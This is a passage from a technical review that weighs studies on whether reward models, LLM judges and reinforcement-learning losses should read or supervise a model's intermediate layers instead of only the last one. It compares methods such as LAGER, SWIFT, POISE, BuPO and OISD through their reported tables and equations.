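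Some evidence comes from hallucination detection, a task much closer to reward modelling. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the state at an answer's last token to detect whether the answer was wrong. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied with the model and dataset. They tested several rules for finding it, including one based on intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary locally. They estimated this dimension from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each state and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $k$ dimensions, $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-k}$, so the two distances become more alike as the dimension grows.

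Intrinsic dimension often peaked in the middle of the network and then again, higher, near the top. Wang, Cao and colleagues suspect that the later peak reflects the return of surface detail needed to predict the next word, so their rule takes the first peak, ignoring any that a long steady rise follows. The scores below give the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, averaged over five question-answering datasets or two summarisation datasets:

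| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Mistral-7B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Mistral-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effective number of directions | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss of a trained detector | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

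The first peak did best overall, but on questions it was barely better than training a detector on every layer and comparing validation losses. Training and comparing the detectors took about 30 seconds for all 32 layers, while computing intrinsic dimension took 10.

Choosing several layers is harder, because two good layers may hold the same information. LOES picks its first layer by how well a linear model fits the labels, and then removes from every other layer whatever the chosen ones can already predict:

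$$\tilde X_l = X_l - X_C\,(X_C^\top X_C+\varepsilon I)^{-1}X_C^\top X_l$$

Each row of $X_l$ is one example's state at layer $l$, $X_C$ contains the states of the chosen layers side by side, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. LOES next adds the layer whose remainder best predicts the errors so far, with adjustments that favour layers that vary evenly across many directions. When Batra and colleagues trained a classifier on all 220 possible sets of three layers in the 12-layer BERT-base, LOES's choice came within 1.2 points of the best set on one task and 1.7 on another. With ModernBERT, LOES took 5 seconds. Picking the four layers with the most accurate separate probes worked just as well but took 14 minutes.

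In MolmoBot, the researchers used activation patching to find the useful layers. They copied what the action head reads at one layer during one run into another run with a different target, then measured how far the planned movement shifted. Patching layer 24 alone moved it more than halfway to the first run's target. This method needs a trained model that already reads every layer, so it is more useful for simplifying an existing model than for designing a new one.

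A developer hardly needs these shortcuts for a reward model with a frozen backbone and a linear head. One pass over the labelled answers produces the states at every layer, and training 32 linear heads on them takes little compute. If training also changes the backbone, each layer needs its own full training run, and a measure computed on the frozen model may not predict which layer will work best.

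## Reward models and judges that read intermediate layers

To test premise 4 for answer scoring, a study can keep the backbone, the labelled answers and the type of head the same and change only the layer the head reads. Few studies do this. Most compare a head that reads several layers with the model's written verdict or with a separate reward model. A gain over a written verdict is a reason to prefer an intermediate layer only if it comes from information that is hard to read from the last layer. The gain may instead come from training the head on labelled examples that the written verdict never used.

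### How LAGER computes a score

A judge model typically reads a question, an answer and a scoring rubric, then writes a number after the word "Score:". That number doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different score. Two answers can both get a 7 even if the model nearly gave one of them a 5. An existing remedy is the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the expected score is 4.1, while the written score is 4.

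Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, extend the expected score to all layers with a method called LAGER. It has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the position where the score is about to appear, after the embedding and after each of the $L$ layers.
2. Multiply each state by the unembedding, and keep only the logits $z_l[s]$ of the allowed scores $s$, such as 1 to 5.
3. Combine the layers with one weight per layer.
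4. Turn the combined logits into probabilities and compute the expected score.

$$z[s]=\sum_{l=0}^{L} w_l\,z_l[s], \qquad p(s)=\frac{e^{z[s]}}{\sum_{s'}e^{z[s']}}, \qquad r=\sum_s s\,p(s)$$

In the untuned version, every weight is $1/(L+1)$. The tuned version keeps the backbone frozen and learns the weights from 1,000 human-rated examples. Its loss favours a high probability for the human score and an expected score close to that score. Lai and colleagues tune the weights once for each backbone and use them on every benchmark.

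Although LAGER combines logits, the unembedding is linear, so the result is the same as combining the hidden states first:

$$\sum_l w_l\,W_U h^{(l)} = W_U\sum_l w_l\,h^{(l)}$$

LAGER needs so few labels because it only takes a weighted average of layers and uses a head already learned in pretraining. But it can read each layer only along the directions that the unembedding uses for the number tokens, so it can't use information about an answer's quality that a layer stores in another direction.

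Lai and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks where people rated answers from 1 to 5. FLASK covers 12 criteria such as factuality and readability, HelpSteer covers five including helpfulness and correctness, and BiGGen Bench covers 77 varied tasks. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings. Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks and two prompts, one where the judge gives its score immediately and one where it reasons first.

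| Judge | Written score | Expected score, last layer | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

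Tuned LAGER had a higher correlation than the last layer's expected score in all six models, by 0.010 to 0.075. The "up to 7.5%" improvement in the paper's abstract refers to this 0.075 difference in correlation. For comparison, Prometheus2-7B, a model fine-tuned as a judge, averaged 0.431, and GPT-4o-mini's expected score averaged 0.547. Weighting all layers equally made InternLM3 worse, so mixing in every layer without tuning can hurt results.

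Most of LAGER's gain disappears when the judge writes out its reasoning first. Tuned LAGER raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 0.401 to 0.491 without reasoning, but only from 0.458 to 0.476 with it.

### How much of LAGER's gain comes from the layers

Lai and colleagues also computed expected scores from one layer at a time in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers. Agreement with people was low or negative in the bottom layers, highest from about layer 20 to layer 30, and lower again at the top. This pattern closely matches premise 3. They attribute the drop at the top to the last layer being specialized for predicting the next token.

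Differences in logit scale between layers could also produce part of this pattern. Logits usually grow towards the top of the network, and larger logits give more extreme probabilities. This changes the expected scores and can change the ranking of answers. Suppose the allowed scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the last layer gives answer A the logits (0, 4, 3) and answer B the logits (3, 4, 4.5). The expected scores are 2.25 for A and 2.42 for B. Dividing all the logits by 4 changes them to 2.19 for A and 2.12 for B, which reverses the ranking without any information from another layer.

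LAGER changes the scale too, because the weights multiply the logits. A fair control would therefore use the last layer alone, with a tuned multiplier for its logits. Lai and colleagues did not test this, but their ablation on two models gives a hint:

| Reader | InternLM3, FLASK | InternLM3, HelpSteer | Mistral-7B, FLASK | Mistral-7B, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, last layer | 0.423 | 0.388 | 0.266 | 0.267 |
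| Top score, all layers, tuned | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.268 | 0.264 |
| Expected score, last layer | 0.515 | 0.453 | 0.239 | 0.296 |
| Expected score, all layers, equal weights | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.338 | 0.401 |
| Expected score, all layers, tuned | 0.545 | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.403 |

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which score has the highest logit, so scale can't affect the first two rows. Adding the other layers helped neither model in those rows. The gains appear only with the expected score, which does depend on scale.

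That isn't conclusive, because the top score is a coarse measure with only five possible values, and the tuning was aimed at the whole distribution. In the single-layer experiment, some intermediate layer also beat the last one when Lai and colleagues used the top score. Picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the results inflates that layer's advantage, but scale can't explain it. Both the layers and the scale probably contribute to LAGER's gain, in unknown proportions.

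### Reading past a wrong verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested hidden-state readers on a much larger set of judges. Their main benchmark is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is actually worse. A judge sees two answers and picks one, and they average its verdict over both orders to cancel any preference for a position. The results for 50 judges average out as follows:

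| Reader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 45.6% |
| Plain average over all layers | 46.1% |
| Trained probe on each layer's verdict | 75.8% |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 84.6% |
| The same probe without surface features | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |
| Always preferring the shorter answer | 79.9% |

The method in the third row uses the logit lens to get one number from each layer and learns a weight for each, so it has 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. The method in the fifth row removes everything that length, position, formatting and similar surface features can predict before training the probe. The probe still does far better than with shuffled labels, which means it uses more than length.

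The plain average is the method most similar to untuned LAGER, and it added only half a point. The large gain came with training on human labels from the same benchmark. It is unclear how much of that gain depends on the lower layers. In a related test, a reader that combined all the layers reached 73.8%, while one part of it alone reached 58.2%. The paper describes that part as the final layer in one place and as the middle layers in another. If it was the final layer, the other layers added about 16 points.

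The advantage mostly disappears where surface features don't mislead the judge. The 41-parameter probe was 1 point worse than the verdict averaged over both orders on JudgeBench, a set of difficult factual and reasoning comparisons, and 2 points worse on HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary preferences about helpfulness and harm. The probes also transfer poorly between benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2 without retraining.

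Mukherjee and Sitaram tested layers directly on two sets of answers in Indian languages, with judges scoring one answer at a time, as in LAGER. They chose each judge's best layer on some examples and compared it with the last layer on others. The chosen layer won for 52% of judges on one set and 50% on the other, which is about chance. But this is weak evidence against LAGER, because the comparison can't show which layer is better if neither agrees with human scores. The average correlation with those scores was −0.006 for the last layer and −0.005 for the chosen layer on the first set, and 0.013 and 0.003 on the second.

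In another experiment, changing the judges' hidden states at 58% of the depth was typically enough to flip the verdict between two answers. When a judge scored a single answer, the score became fixed only at 90% to 100% of the depth. A good layer for reading comparisons may therefore be too low for reading individual scores.

### A linear reward model that reads every layer

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIFT, a reward model that scores an answer from the hidden states of the model that wrote it. The paper uses SWIFT for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers to a question and the reward model picks one.

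SWIFT joins the states from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $h_t$. A linear map turns this vector into a reward $r_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, and the answer's score is the gated average:

$$\tilde g_t = u^\top h_t + c, \qquad r_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad R=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad g_t=\sigma(\tilde g_t)$$

The gate lets a few tokens dominate the score. If one token has a gate of 0.9 and a reward of 2, and another has a gate of 0.1 and a reward of −1, the score is 1.7, while a plain average would be 0.5. The most influential tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer". For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole reward model has about 270,000 parameters, and it learns from 6,000 questions, each with eight answers labelled only as correct or incorrect.

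An experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, motivated the work. Guo and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-8B's states over all the tokens of a solution, reduced each average to 50 numbers, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict whether the solution was correct. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer. In their tests the model solved about 47% of such problems in one attempt, so always guessing "incorrect" would be right about 53% of the time.

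This result supports reading hidden states, but not favoring any particular layer. The flat curve also makes it unclear what the classifier detects. The lowest layers have done little computation and can hardly have checked a proof. They could still encode the problem's topic, its difficulty, or the kind of symbols in the solution, all of which help predict whether the model got it right. Difficulty is useless in best-of-N sampling, where every candidate answers the same question. A layer's accuracy in this experiment may therefore be a poor measure of how well it can choose between answers.

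SWIFT itself does choose well. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers, averaged over three models that wrote them and over choices from 4, 16 and 64 answers:

| Reward model | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | Code comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 52.9% | 85.4% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| Eurus, 7 billion, fine-tuned on the same questions | 51.1% | 88.4% | 67.9% | 63.7% |
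| SWIFT, all layers | 57.5% | 89.0% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| SWIFT, logits only | 52.8% | | | |

The first two rows are ordinary reward models with their own backbones. SWIFT reads different layers and tokens, from a different model, and uses a different head, so these results don't show that reading intermediate layers caused its lead.

The last row is a better comparison. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of reader on the model's logits alone, for use with commercial models whose hidden states aren't available. Since logits are a linear function of the normalised final state, a linear reader of all the logits can compute almost exactly what a linear reader of that state can. On MATH, using every layer scored 4.7 points higher than using the logits. The logits version scored about the same as Skywork-Reward, so at face value SWIFT's whole lead over Skywork-Reward on MATH comes from the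 lower layers. But the logits version has to learn a weight for every token in the vocabulary, which may make it harder to train than a head on the final state.

SWIFT doesn't need every layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, reading only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 gave an average accuracy of 74.5% on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for all layers. The biggest loss was on MATH with 64 answers to choose from, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 60.0%. The four layers include the last one, so this result doesn't show how well the other three would do without it.

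### AdaJudge's depth router

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, start from much the same view of the last layer as premises 1 and 2. Their reward model has a "depth router", which sounds like a way to choose among the backbone's layers. It actually works on new layers. They add two or three small transformer blocks above the last layer, and the router mixes the outputs of those blocks:

$$H^{(k)}=\mathcal T_k\big(H^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad \tilde H=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,H^{(k)}$$

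Here $H^{(0)}$ contains the backbone's final hidden states, $\mathcal T_k$ is the $k$-th new block, and the weights $\alpha_k$ depend on the average of the final states. AdaJudge does not read the backbone's intermediate layers.

A second router mixes three ways of summarising the tokens: the last token, the mean over the answer and a learned weighted average. Miao and colleagues trained everything on about 40,500 human preference pairs, adjusting the backbone with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to its weights. Their results for Qwen3-4B separate the new blocks from the new summary:

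| Summary of the tokens | New blocks and depth router | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | No | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Last token | Yes | 69.2% | 65.1% |
| Mixture of three | No | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| Mixture of three | Yes | 70.8% | 66.0% |

The new blocks and router together add 1.0 to 1.6 points on RM-Bench and about 3 points on JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors despite differences in style. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the 3.4-point gain in the last two rows comes from 12 more correct answers. Miao and colleagues always removed the blocks and the router together, so the router's own contribution is unknown.

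If the gain is real, it fits the part of premise 2 about information becoming harder to read, but it suggests a different remedy from premise 4's. When the useful information is still in the last layer, a few extra layers trained on preferences can make it readable again, and the reward model keeps everything the backbone has computed.

### Signals that get stronger with depth

Some results favour the upper layers. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models as they scored summaries. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features. A few features, concentrated in later layers, separated good summaries from bad ones. Probes that read a few dozen of them usually agreed with experts better than the judges' reported scores did, so a trained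 probe can improve on a written score even when it reads from near the top layer. In tests of R2M, a reward-modelling method from January 2026, hidden states also matched preferences more closely in deeper layers.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* argues that evaluating text takes much less capacity than writing it, because even small models that write poorly have rich signals about quality in their hidden states. If so, a reward model might not need all of its layers. Reading a small model's middle layers could be enough, though reading its last layer could also work.

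Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on nine ordinary reward models suggest the opposite. Scores from a middle layer correlated with human labels at 0.355, compared with 0.055 for scores from the models' own heads. The 0.355 comes from the best layer, which may inflate it, and 0.055 is surprisingly low for models trained to predict human preferences.

Only a few of these comparisons change the layer and little else:

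| Comparison | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier at each layer (Guo and colleagues) | None | About 80% accuracy at every layer |
| Best layer against last, single answers (Mukherjee and Sitaram) | None | Best layer ahead for about half the judges |
| Expected score from each layer (Lai and colleagues) | Scale of the logits | Layers 20 to 30 of 32 ahead |
| LAGER against the last layer's expected score | Scale and tuned weights | LAGER ahead by 0.010 to 0.075 |
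| SWIFT on all layers against logits | Number and scale of inputs | All layers ahead by 4.7 points |
| Hidden-state probe against verdict (Mukherjee and Sitaram) | Type of reader and use of labels | Probe ahead by 39 points |
| SWIFT against ordinary reward models | Tokens, head and backbone | SWIFT usually ahead |
| AdaJudge with and without new blocks | Extra layers, same backbone layer | New blocks ahead by 1.0 and 3.4 points |

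The two comparisons that change only the layer show no advantage for intermediate layers, though both have weaknesses. Every comparison that does show an advantage also changes something else. The most persuasive of these are LAGER's single-layer curves and SWIFT's gain over logits, where the other changes are small.

### From scoring answers to training a model

Premise 4 covers training as well as scoring. The mildest way to use a score in training is to select the data with it. Lai and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to score 52,000 instruction examples, kept the top 10%, and fine-tuned another Llama model on them. They measured how often its answers beat GPT-4's, correcting for length.

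| Training examples | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 7.7% |
| Top 10% by last layer's expected score | 11.5% |
| Top 10% by LAGER, equal weights | 11.8% |
| 10% with the longest responses | 11.8% |
| Top 10% by LAGER, tuned | 12.7% |

Tuned LAGER did best, but with 805 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1 point. Its lead over the last layer's score is about that size, and choosing the longest responses did nearly as well.

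Mukherjee and Sitaram used a probe to label preference pairs. They trained small models on these labels with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with people on 46.3% of test pairs after training on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, the corresponding figures were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%. These results show that a signal from hidden states can train a model well, at least where the judge's verdicts are bad. They don't isolate the effect of the layer, because the probe was trained on human labels, which the judge's verdicts didn't use.

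Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use hidden states inside reinforcement learning, with a method called POISE. The model in training answers a question $x$ with a text $y$, and a program checks whether it is correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the answer more or less likely according to how much its reward $R$ exceeds a baseline $b$, the reward one would have expected on that question:

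$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing $y$. A good baseline makes training steadier. GRPO, a common method, uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline. PPO, another common method, trains a second large model to predict the reward, which roughly doubles the computing resources needed.

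POISE predicts the baseline with a linear probe on the model's own states from one fixed layer. The probe's inputs are the average state over the last few tokens of the question, the average state over the last few tokens of the reasoning, and some measures of the model's uncertainty about its words. It is trained to predict the reward of other answers to the same question.

POISE samples two answers and uses each one's states to predict the baseline for the other, because a baseline computed from an answer's own states would distort the gradient for that answer. Suppose both answers are correct, with a reward of 1, and the probe predicts 0.6 from the first and 0.5 from the second. The first answer's reward then exceeds its baseline by $1-0.5=0.5$, and the second's by $1-0.6=0.4$. If each answer's baseline were the other's reward, both differences would be 0, and the model would learn nothing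 from the pair.

Needing only two answers per question also leaves room for more questions. For a fixed total of $B$ answers, with $m$ per question, Choi and colleagues show that the gradient's covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The two matrices describe how gradients vary between answers to the same question and between different questions. Reducing the number of answers per question from eight to two cuts the second term to a quarter.

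On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, the probe predicted the model's success rate more accurately than a separately trained model of the same size, but it had inputs that the separate model lacked, including hidden states from the reasoning. In training on six kinds of reasoning task, POISE beat DAPO, a strong version of GRPO, with the same amount of computation. POISE is good evidence that hidden states can supply a useful training signal, but neither comparison varied the layer, so it provides little evidence about whether that signal should come from a layer below the last.

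POISE can also tolerate an inaccurate probe. The reward still comes from the program that checks the answer, and because of the cross-over between answers, a poor baseline adds noise without changing which behaviour the gradient favours on average. *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) uses probes as the reward itself, so their mistakes directly affect what the model learns. Optimising a model against a probe of its own hidden states can make the probe unreliable, so a layer that gives accurate scores while the model is frozen may not remain a good source of reward once training begins.

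## Losses and training targets placed at intermediate layers

Training a reward head on a frozen model leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a loss at layer $l$ updates the weights that produce that layer's state. The layers above then receive inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. This doesn't matter in a reward model that ends at layer $l$, but if the model still has to generate text with all its layers, the upper layers must adapt. A layer whose state is useful to a reward head may therefore be a poor place to apply a loss.

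### Which weights an intermediate loss changes

Suppose training combines the usual loss at the top of the network with a second loss at layer $l$, weighted by $\lambda$. The gradient for the weights $\theta_k$ of layer $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{top}}}{\partial \theta_k} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L_l}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_l}{\partial \theta_k} = 0 \ \text{ for } k>l$$

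With the intermediate loss alone, the layers above $l$ get no gradient. If that loss decodes the state with the unembedding matrix, its error signal still passes through the gradient bottleneck described earlier, and the loss also updates the matrix. The model decodes the last layer's output with the same matrix, so the final predictions can change even where the state does not.

Training an early layer to output the right answer can make the network's final output wrong if the later layers don't change too. Suppose a network has two layers that each output one number. The first layer outputs 1, the second doubles it, and the right answer is 2. If an intermediate loss trains the first layer to output 2 and the second layer still doubles its input, the network outputs 4. If the ordinary loss keeps training the second layer at the same time, that layer can learn to pass its input through unchanged,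 which keeps the network's output close to 2.

Older work mostly combined losses at intermediate layers with a loss at the output. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie et al., 2015) added losses to the hidden layers of image classifiers, alongside the usual output loss, to give early layers a more direct training signal. People still call this practice deep supervision.

### Bottom-up Policy Optimization

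Tan and colleagues' method, Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO), starts with a short period of reinforcement learning at one intermediate layer, then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole model. The internal policy $\pi^{(l)}$ is the logit-lens distribution at layer $l$, computed without the final normalisation.

The full model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program marks them right or wrong. As in GRPO, each answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The internal training then maximises, averaged over tokens,

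$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi^{(l)}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Clipping limits how much each batch of answers can change the internal policy. For example, if layer 6 gave a token in a correct answer a probability of 0.0010, the objective rewards raising it to 0.0012 but no further until the model has generated new answers.

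The full model, not layer 6, generates all the answers, and $\rho$ does not correct for this. Training raises the probability that layer 6 gives to tokens from successful answers and lowers the probability it gives to tokens from failed ones. The reward comes from the program that checks the answers, so BuPO avoids the danger of using a probe as the reward.

Tan and colleagues trained layer 6 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers for 30 steps and then used GRPO. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 58.51%, compared with 55.08% for GRPO alone and 47.44% for the untrained model. When they repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the average gain was 3.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B, and the scores varied little between seeds.

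Running the internal training for too long damages the model. With 50 steps instead of 30, the average fell to 42.11%, below the untrained model, and with 70 steps it fell to 9.89%. Ordinary training followed in each case but did not repair the damage. The two-layer example suggests that this happens because the upper 30 layers get no gradient during the internal phase while their inputs keep changing. In a separate run that trained only layer 6, that layer's predictions stayed close to those of later layers at first and then diverged, at about the same time as the full model became worse at predicting text. Changes to the shared unembedding may have added to the damage.

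One of Tan and colleagues' controls makes the gain harder to interpret. They kept the ordinary loss at the last layer throughout and cut the learning rate of the layers above layer 6 to a tenth. On Qwen3-4B this scored 58.12%, almost as much as BuPO, so most of the gain on that model could come from changing the lower layers more than the upper ones, rather than from the internal policy. On OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with further pretraining, the same control scored slightly below GRPO, while BuPO scored slightly above it.

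The other control restored the usual normalisation before the unembedding. BuPO's average then dropped to 56.8% on Qwen3-4B and to 64.0% on Qwen3-8B, where GRPO averaged 64.2%. If the gain came from information at layer 6 that reward training can use, one would expect the gain to survive such a small change in how the loss is computed from that layer's state.

### Which layer works best for reinforcement learning

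Tan and colleagues tried three layers in each of four models:

| Model | Layer trained first | Share of depth | Average accuracy | Change from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 of 36 | 17% | 58.51% | +3.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 72% | 57.98% | +2.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 of 36 | 97% | 58.34% | +3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 36 | 17% | 66.36% | +2.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 of 36 | 58% | 53.56% | −10.67 |
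| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | 97% | 60.66% | −3.57 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 6 of 28 | 21% | 4.43% | −14.15 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 16 of 28 | 57% | 6.89% | −11.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26 of 28 | 93% | 19.59% | +1.01 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 6 of 32 | 19% | 4.27% | −19.84 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% | 4.03% | −20.08 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 30 of 32 | 94% | 27.79% | +3.68 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the best OctoThinker layers have the numbers 27 and 31.)

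These results count against premise 4, which recommends layers between half and nine-tenths of the depth. In each model, exactly one of the three layers lies in that range, and it was never the best. On Qwen3-4B it gave the smallest gain, though all three layers did nearly equally well. On the other three models, training it gave results at least 10 points worse than GRPO's. The best layer was either far below the recommended range or just above it.

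The experiment tested only one layer per model, so it doesn't rule out the whole range. Tan and colleagues also varied the length of the internal phase only for layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, and a layer that fails after 20 or 30 steps might help after 10. A layer where this loss does harm could still be a good place to attach a reward head.

Tan and colleagues propose choosing the last layer where entropy rises. They count a rise when the distribution decoded from what the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream has higher entropy than the one decoded from the block's input. In Qwen3-4B the entropy rises through layer 6, stays about level until layer 26 and then falls. In the Llama models it keeps rising slightly until almost the last layer. The layer chosen by this rule was the best of the three candidates in all four models, which random choices would achieve only once in 81 attempts. Still,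 the three scores for Qwen3-4B are nearly tied, and with so few candidates a cruder rule might have done as well.

### The last layer as teacher

Liu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *OISD*, keep both losses active throughout training. Their loss at layer $l$ teaches it to match the last layer's predictions on the model's own answers:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{logit}} = \mathbb E_t\Big[A_t\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{(l)},\,p_t^{(L)}\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \quad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

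KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69 nats. For example, if layer 6 splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the last layer splits it 90 to 10, JS is about 0.10. The training treats $p_t^{(L)}$ as a fixed target, so this loss pulls layer $l$ towards the last layer without pulling the last layer towards layer $l$. In answers with a negative advantage, the sign flips and the loss pushes layer $l$ away from the last layer.

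A second loss does the same for attention patterns, comparing each head in layer $l$ with the head of the same number in the last layer. This pairing is rather arbitrary, because head numbers have no meaning across layers. Still, on Qwen3-4B, training with this loss alone gave slightly better results than training with the prediction loss alone (63.1% against 61.7%), and using both reached 64.75%.

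| Model | GRPO | BuPO | OISD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.08% | 58.51% | 64.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.23% | 66.36% | 66.72% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.58% | 19.59% | 19.91% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.11% | 27.79% | 30.09% |

OISD did not collapse during 300 training steps, probably because GRPO keeps updating the upper layers while layer 6 changes, as in the second version of the two-layer example.

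The size of the gain on Qwen3-4B is less certain. The GRPO and BuPO scores are identical to those Tan and colleagues published, so they probably come from those earlier runs, and differences in software or evaluation could explain part of the gain. Oddly, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with OISD beats the 8-billion one on the MATH500 problems, 91.0% to 89.4%. OISD adds less than half a point to BuPO on the two models where BuPO was already close to GRPO or the score was high.

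The choice of layer made little difference. Qwen3-4B scored 64.75% with layer 6 as the student, 63.11% with layer 26, 65.29% with layer 35, and 64.08% with all three supervised at once. Scores with layer 6 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points over three seeds, so layers 6 and 35 are about equal and layer 26 looks slightly worse. Layer 26 is again the only one of the three in the range that premise 4 favours.

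OISD also reverses the direction of the original argument, because the useful signal goes from the last layer to an earlier one. This shows that an intermediate loss can help even when its target comes from the last layer. It doesn't contradict premise 2, which is about information that next-token prediction doesn't need.

### Aligning the states of correct answers

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, apply a loss directly to hidden states. When several of a model's answers to a problem are correct, their method, Hidden-Align, takes each one's state at the token just before the final answer begins and pulls these states towards each other. For a set $P$ of pairs of correct answers, the loss is

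$$\mathcal L_{\cos} = 1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

They add it, with a weight of 0.001, to the loss of DAPO, a strong version of GRPO. They reason that correct solutions reach the same conclusion by different routes, so pulling their states together should strengthen what they have in common. At the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity at that token is already about 0.84, compared with about 0.4 in the middle of the reasoning.

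With the loss at the last layer, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.2 for Qwen3-4B and 5.4 for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-4B, Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tried other layers, on four of the benchmarks:

| Layer with the alignment loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 41.74% |
| 16 of 36 | 43.85% |
| 24 of 36 | 43.88% |
| 28 of 36 | 43.22% |
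| 32 of 36 | 44.19% |
| 36 of 36 | 49.68% |

This result favours the last layer more clearly than any other in the training experiments. All four intermediate layers lie in or near the recommended range, but each gained only 1.5 to 2.5 points.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because every layer used the weight that worked best at the last one. The gradient of one cosine term is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(h_i,h_j)}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\big(\hat h_j-\cos(h_i,h_j)\,\hat h_i\big)$$

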